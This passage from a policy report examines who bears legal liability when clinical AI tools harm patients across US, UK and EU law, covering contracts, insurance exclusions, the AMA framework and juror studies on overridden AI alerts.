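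American patients face further obstacles. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, and federal approval of some medical devices blocks claims under state law. A developer may also argue that it had to warn only the doctor, who was supposed to take the warning into account.

The family of the woman with asthma, whose second sepsis alert the night doctor dismissed, could try several claims:

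| Defendant | Type of claim | What the family would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Night doctor | Negligence | A competent doctor would have examined her or found out why a colleague overrode the first alert |
| Hospital | Vicarious liability | The night doctor was negligent and worked for the hospital |
| Hospital | Its own negligence | A careful hospital would have given staff somewhere to record the reason for an override |
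| Developer | Product liability | The override screen was defective |

In every claim, the family would also have to show that the failure contributed to the patient's death, for example because prompt treatment would probably have saved her. The claims against the doctor and the doctor's employer look easiest, because the record shows that the patient's pulse was 122 and that the doctor dismissed an alert. A claim about the screen would need expert evidence on software design.

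*Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, from NSO, a company that insures US nurses, lists factors that affect a tool's legal risk, including how likely the tool is to be wrong, how serious the harm could be, how easily a patient could prove negligence, and whether a clinician, the patient or another system has an opportunity to catch the error. A good opportunity to catch errors makes harm less likely, but it also makes a clinician who misses one easier to sue.

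### How a contract moves the cost

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Patients don't sign such agreements and rarely see them, but a clause about who makes the decisions can still influence what a court thinks the developer was responsible for.

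Other contract terms apply when someone has to pay. Under an indemnification clause, one party promises to cover certain losses of the other. A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. Suppose a court awards a patient $2 million and finds the developer 60% at fault and the hospital 40%. The developer's share is $1.2 million and the hospital's is $800,000. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the developer for claims arising from clinical use, the hospital pays the whole $2 million.

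A cap on the developer's liability can have nearly the same effect. In some places the patient can collect the full $2 million award from the hospital, which must then recover the developer's $1.2 million share. If the contract caps the developer's liability to the hospital at a year's fees of $100,000, the hospital bears the remaining $1.9 million. The patient receives the same amount either way, but the developer has much less reason to prevent future errors.

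National Law Review's *Client Alert*, which covers software contracts in general, reports that vendors increasingly provide AI output "as is" and make customers responsible for validating all of it. Vendors have a fair point that no one can guarantee the accuracy of a language model. But a hospital that buys an AI scribe under these terms to save its doctors time has promised that somebody will check every sentence. If a doctor misses an invented allergy in a note, the vendor can say that the hospital failed to do the checking it agreed to do.

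NSO advises buyers to use a buyer's market to negotiate indemnification, adequate developer insurance, information that helps them monitor the tool, and exemption from the disclaimers in its terms of use. Vendors may resist broad indemnities, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, especially where they use one client's data to improve their models for others. A health system with 50 hospitals can insist on better terms, but a practice with three doctors will probably have to accept the standard contract or choose another product.

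Insurance may not cover the remaining cost. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* reports that in January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which publishes standard policy wording in the United States, issued an optional exclusion for injuries arising from generative AI. Many leading insurers have filed to adopt its new AI forms. These forms apply to general liability policies, not malpractice cover, but at least one insurer has a similar exclusion for professional liability. Another insurer, Berkley, has introduced an exclusion for claims arising from any use of AI "by any person or entity".

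The same article considers a case in which an AI scribe invents a critical detail in a note, the doctor misses it, and a fatal misdiagnosis follows. If the doctor read the note and overlooked the invented detail, her malpractice policy should cover the claim. Coverage is less certain if the software put the detail straight into a prescription order that nobody read. If the policy has a broad exclusion, a court could hold a doctor or hospital liable with no insurer to pay, and a patient might then struggle to collect the award.

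### The AMA's framework

In 2023 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US physicians, said it would continue to press for limits on physicians' liability for using AI. It later disagreed with the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline doctors. According to Law360, Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA objected that the federation's principles would make the physician "solely liable" for harm caused with AI tools. He favoured shared liability, with responsibility going to whoever is best placed to mitigate the harm. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, was surprised by the emphasis on physicians and thought hospitals that buy or introduce AI poorly should bear some of the liability.

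On 13 October 2026 the AMA released a non-binding governance framework for AI that performs clinical functions. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, how much each participant has to answer for depends on what they had the authority to decide, how much they controlled, what they knew about the risks and whether they could have stopped or reduced the harm. These criteria resemble the four conditions for detection, but add authority, which the nurse in Nevada lacked.

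The liability framework followed on 29 October. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework gives physicians, developers and health systems distinct duties to keep the tools from harming patients, and that it targets vendors' indemnification clauses. The AMA's main argument is that physicians should not have to stand between clinical AI and patient harm when much of the technology's development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The indemnification clauses matter because they could undermine a fair division of duties by passing the developer's share of the cost back to the buyer.

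The opinion piece in Becker's Hospital Review proposes the same three-way division and gives examples of the duties:

| Developers | Health systems | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Design choices and quality of the data | Careful purchasing and local testing | Appropriate use |
| Claims about performance, and known limitations | Cybersecurity and fit with the workflow | Checks in proportion to the risk |
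| Disclosure of updates | Governance and training | A record of when they rely on or override the AI |

It also calls for a clinician to make the final decision on every diagnosis and treatment. Each patient would then have an identifiable doctor, but a developer could also use the argument that worked in Alabama.

On 9 November the AMA's House of Delegates, which sets its policy, went further. The AMA will seek laws to protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline to follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The policy would make the vendor, manufacturer or distributor liable when a defective product harms a patient. Bettelheim adds that the AMA wants to protect physicians who use a tool as intended, and to hold hospitals, insurers and vendors liable if they require the use of a product that then causes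 harm. AI companies would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

There is a good case for protecting physicians who reject the software's advice, because otherwise a doctor who thinks an alert is wrong may follow it anyway for fear of a lawsuit. There is also a case for protecting physicians who use a tool properly. The AMA gives the example of a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, where the physician may have no way to verify what data the software received.

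But if both protections were unconditional, a doctor would be safe whether she followed the advice or rejected it, and she would have no legal reason to check it. A doctor who prescribes a drug that she should know is unsafe in pregnancy should not escape liability just because software suggested it. A narrower law could protect her only if her decision was reasonable. Negligence law is already supposed to do this, although a doctor who wins may spend years defending the case.

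If a screening tool misses a cancer while performing as well as its vendor promised, the vendor may not be liable because the tool was not defective. If the law also protects the radiologist who used it as intended, the patient may have nobody to sue. Legislators who adopted both protections would need another way to compensate patients, such as a public fund.

The AMA's members would benefit from these changes, and the other groups have interests of their own. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, because outsiders can't easily find flaws in opaque software. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, is urging the US Food and Drug Administration to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices, and opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. These positions concern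 oversight and don't directly address the AMA's liability proposals, but each group would leave more of the work to others.

Courts may decide who is liable before legislatures do. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are finding companies that design, train and deploy AI responsible for what it does. The Alabama case had the opposite outcome, so liability may still depend heavily on the contract and the state.

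State legislatures have so far concentrated on oversight. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that California enacted a law requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when using clinical AI. The Federation of State Medical Boards convened a group in October to develop recommendations for boards that oversee the use of these tools. A right to independent judgement helps a clinician who disagrees with the software, but it may also make it harder for her to argue later that she had to follow the software's advice.

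### Britain and the "liability sink"

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, researchers mostly from York and Bradford, make a similar complaint about British law in *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence* (2024). They compare the clinician to a heat sink, the part of a machine that draws off unwanted heat, because the clinician absorbs liability for the AI's recommendation but has little say in how the software reached it. Elish's moral crumple zone describes how people assign blame after an accident, whereas the liability sink concerns legal claims.

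In the most common design, software recommends something and a clinician accepts or rejects it. The clinician still owes the patient a duty of care, so the patient can bring an ordinary negligence claim over the clinician's decision. A claim against the developer is harder. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers software supplied on its own. To claim negligence, the patient would have to show what the developer did wrong inside a complex model. The patient therefore has a strong reason to sue over the clinician's decision instead.

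In the National Health Service (NHS), though, the clinician rarely pays the damages. A hospital patient in England normally sues the NHS trust that runs the hospital, and a state scheme covers the claim. A similar scheme has covered general practice since 2019. The trust can try to recover a share from the supplier if their contract allows it. The public health service is therefore usually the financial "sink". Doctors in private practice depend on their own indemnity, often from a body such as the Medical Protection Society.

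NHS clinicians still have to account for what they did, even if the NHS pays all the damages. A doctor may face a hospital investigation or a complaint to the General Medical Council, which can restrict or end her right to practise, and no contract can transfer that risk to a vendor. The Royal College of Physicians' concern that clinicians will bear more responsibility for AI scribes is therefore reasonable.

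Lawton and colleagues prefer software that gives clinicians relevant information to software that tells them what to decide. This would make clinicians' responsibility fit their role better, but it might not prevent automation bias, since marks on an image were enough to mislead readers in the British mammogram experiment. Reforming product liability would address the cost more directly. In 2025 the Law Commission of England and Wales began a review of the 1987 Act, partly because of AI and other digital products.

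### What European law asks of developers and hospitals

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates the human check itself and puts its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs certification by an outside body. An AI scribe that only summarises a consultation usually falls outside this group because it is not a medical device.

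Article 14 requires providers, the Act's term for developers, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people doing so must be able to:

- understand the system's capabilities and limits, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the output
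- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system safely

Article 26 covers deployers, such as hospitals. A hospital must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, tell the provider about risks and serious incidents, and stop using the system if there is reason to think it is dangerous. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and make sure any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative.

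"Authority and support" are the most useful words in that list for a nurse who objects to a protocol. A hospital would have trouble showing that she had either if it told her to oversee an alert but punished her for disregarding it, or if it made her monitor its AI tools without giving her enough time.

Article 14's duty to keep people aware of automation bias looks weaker. In the simulator experiment by Skitka and colleagues, teaching students about automation bias only partly protected them, so a provider that meets the duty with a paragraph in the manual may change very little. Article 14 also covers design, and a provider could do more by letting the radiologist record her verdict before the software shows its marks.

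These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 law that amended the Act, postponed them until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. For software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, which is on a separate high-risk list, the duties start on 2 December 2027. European medical device law applies in the meantime.

The AI Act imposes fines but doesn't compensate patients. The new Product Liability Directive helps with that, and it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a directive from 1985 and makes several changes that matter for clinical AI:

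| Question | Answer under the new directive |
|---|---|
| Is software a product? | Yes, including AI, whether it is sold alone or as part of a device |
| Does the maker's responsibility end at the sale? | No. It can be liable for a harmful update, or for failing to provide one needed for safety |
| How can a patient get evidence? | If her claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence |
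| What if the technology is too complex to prove the case? | A court can presume a defect, or that it caused the harm, if the patient shows that this is likely. The maker can try to disprove it |
| Can a contract exclude the maker's liability to the patient? | No |

The directive also prevents a maker from reducing what it owes a patient because someone else contributed to the harm. If a defective tool hides a tumour and a tired radiologist also misses it, the maker can't pay only half on the grounds that the radiologist should have caught it. The maker may still seek a contribution from the hospital under national law, and the contract between them could affect how they divide the cost.

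The patient still has to establish a defect, either directly or through a presumption. A tool that misses the share of cancers its maker said it would miss may be as safe as the public is entitled to expect, and therefore not defective. But if the tool breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered, the court presumes it is defective. From 2028, a patient could therefore use a breach of Article 14 to support a claim against the developer.

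National law still governs a hospital's own negligence. The 1985 rules still cover tools that were on the market before the deadline, though a large enough update may count as a new product. For several years, two patients harmed by similar tools in the same hospital could therefore have different rights.

### How jurors judge an ignored warning

In the United States, a jury often decides whether a doctor met the standard of care. Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, tested how AI might affect that decision. In the study, 652 American adults read about a radiologist being sued for missing a brain bleed, and 682 others read about one being sued for missing a cancer. Each participant read one of five versions of the case. One version involved no AI. In the others, the AI had either found the problem or missed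 it too, and some participants also learned its error rate. Participants then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the patient.

| Version, without error rates | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it | 73% | 79% |

A radiologist whose AI made the same mistake gained little or no protection, since differences of one and six points could easily be due to chance. A radiologist who overruled a correct AI did much worse. Her reading of the scan was no worse than in the other versions, but the participants knew the AI had warned her.

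At least in the case of the brain bleed, participants who learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms were less likely to side with the patient against the radiologist. This evidence would often be striking in a real trial. In Germany's PRAIM study, for example, few of the safety-net alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. The radiologist's lawyer would need figures from the vendor or the hospital to use such evidence, which is a further reason for the law to require disclosure.

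Treatment decisions may follow a slightly different pattern. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults one of four accounts of a doctor whose decision had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either the standard treatment or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged doctors who accepted a recommendation for standard treatment more favourably than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended an unusual treatment, doctors who rejected it and gave the standard one gained no similar advantage.

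Participants in these experiments read short accounts alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another before reaching a verdict. Both groups know that the patient was harmed, which can make a warning look more obvious than it was at the time.

Both experiments suggest that following the AI is often legally safer for a doctor, even when it means unnecessary tests for her patients. Fear of a lawsuit can also change what she writes. A radiologist could add the same sentence to every report, saying that she had reviewed the AI's output and used her clinical judgement, but this would take no thought and a court would learn almost nothing from it. Or she could write that the marked area was a scar from an operation in 2019 and had not changed since the last mammogram. That takes longer, but a court could see why she rejected the alert,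 and the next radiologist would have something to check.
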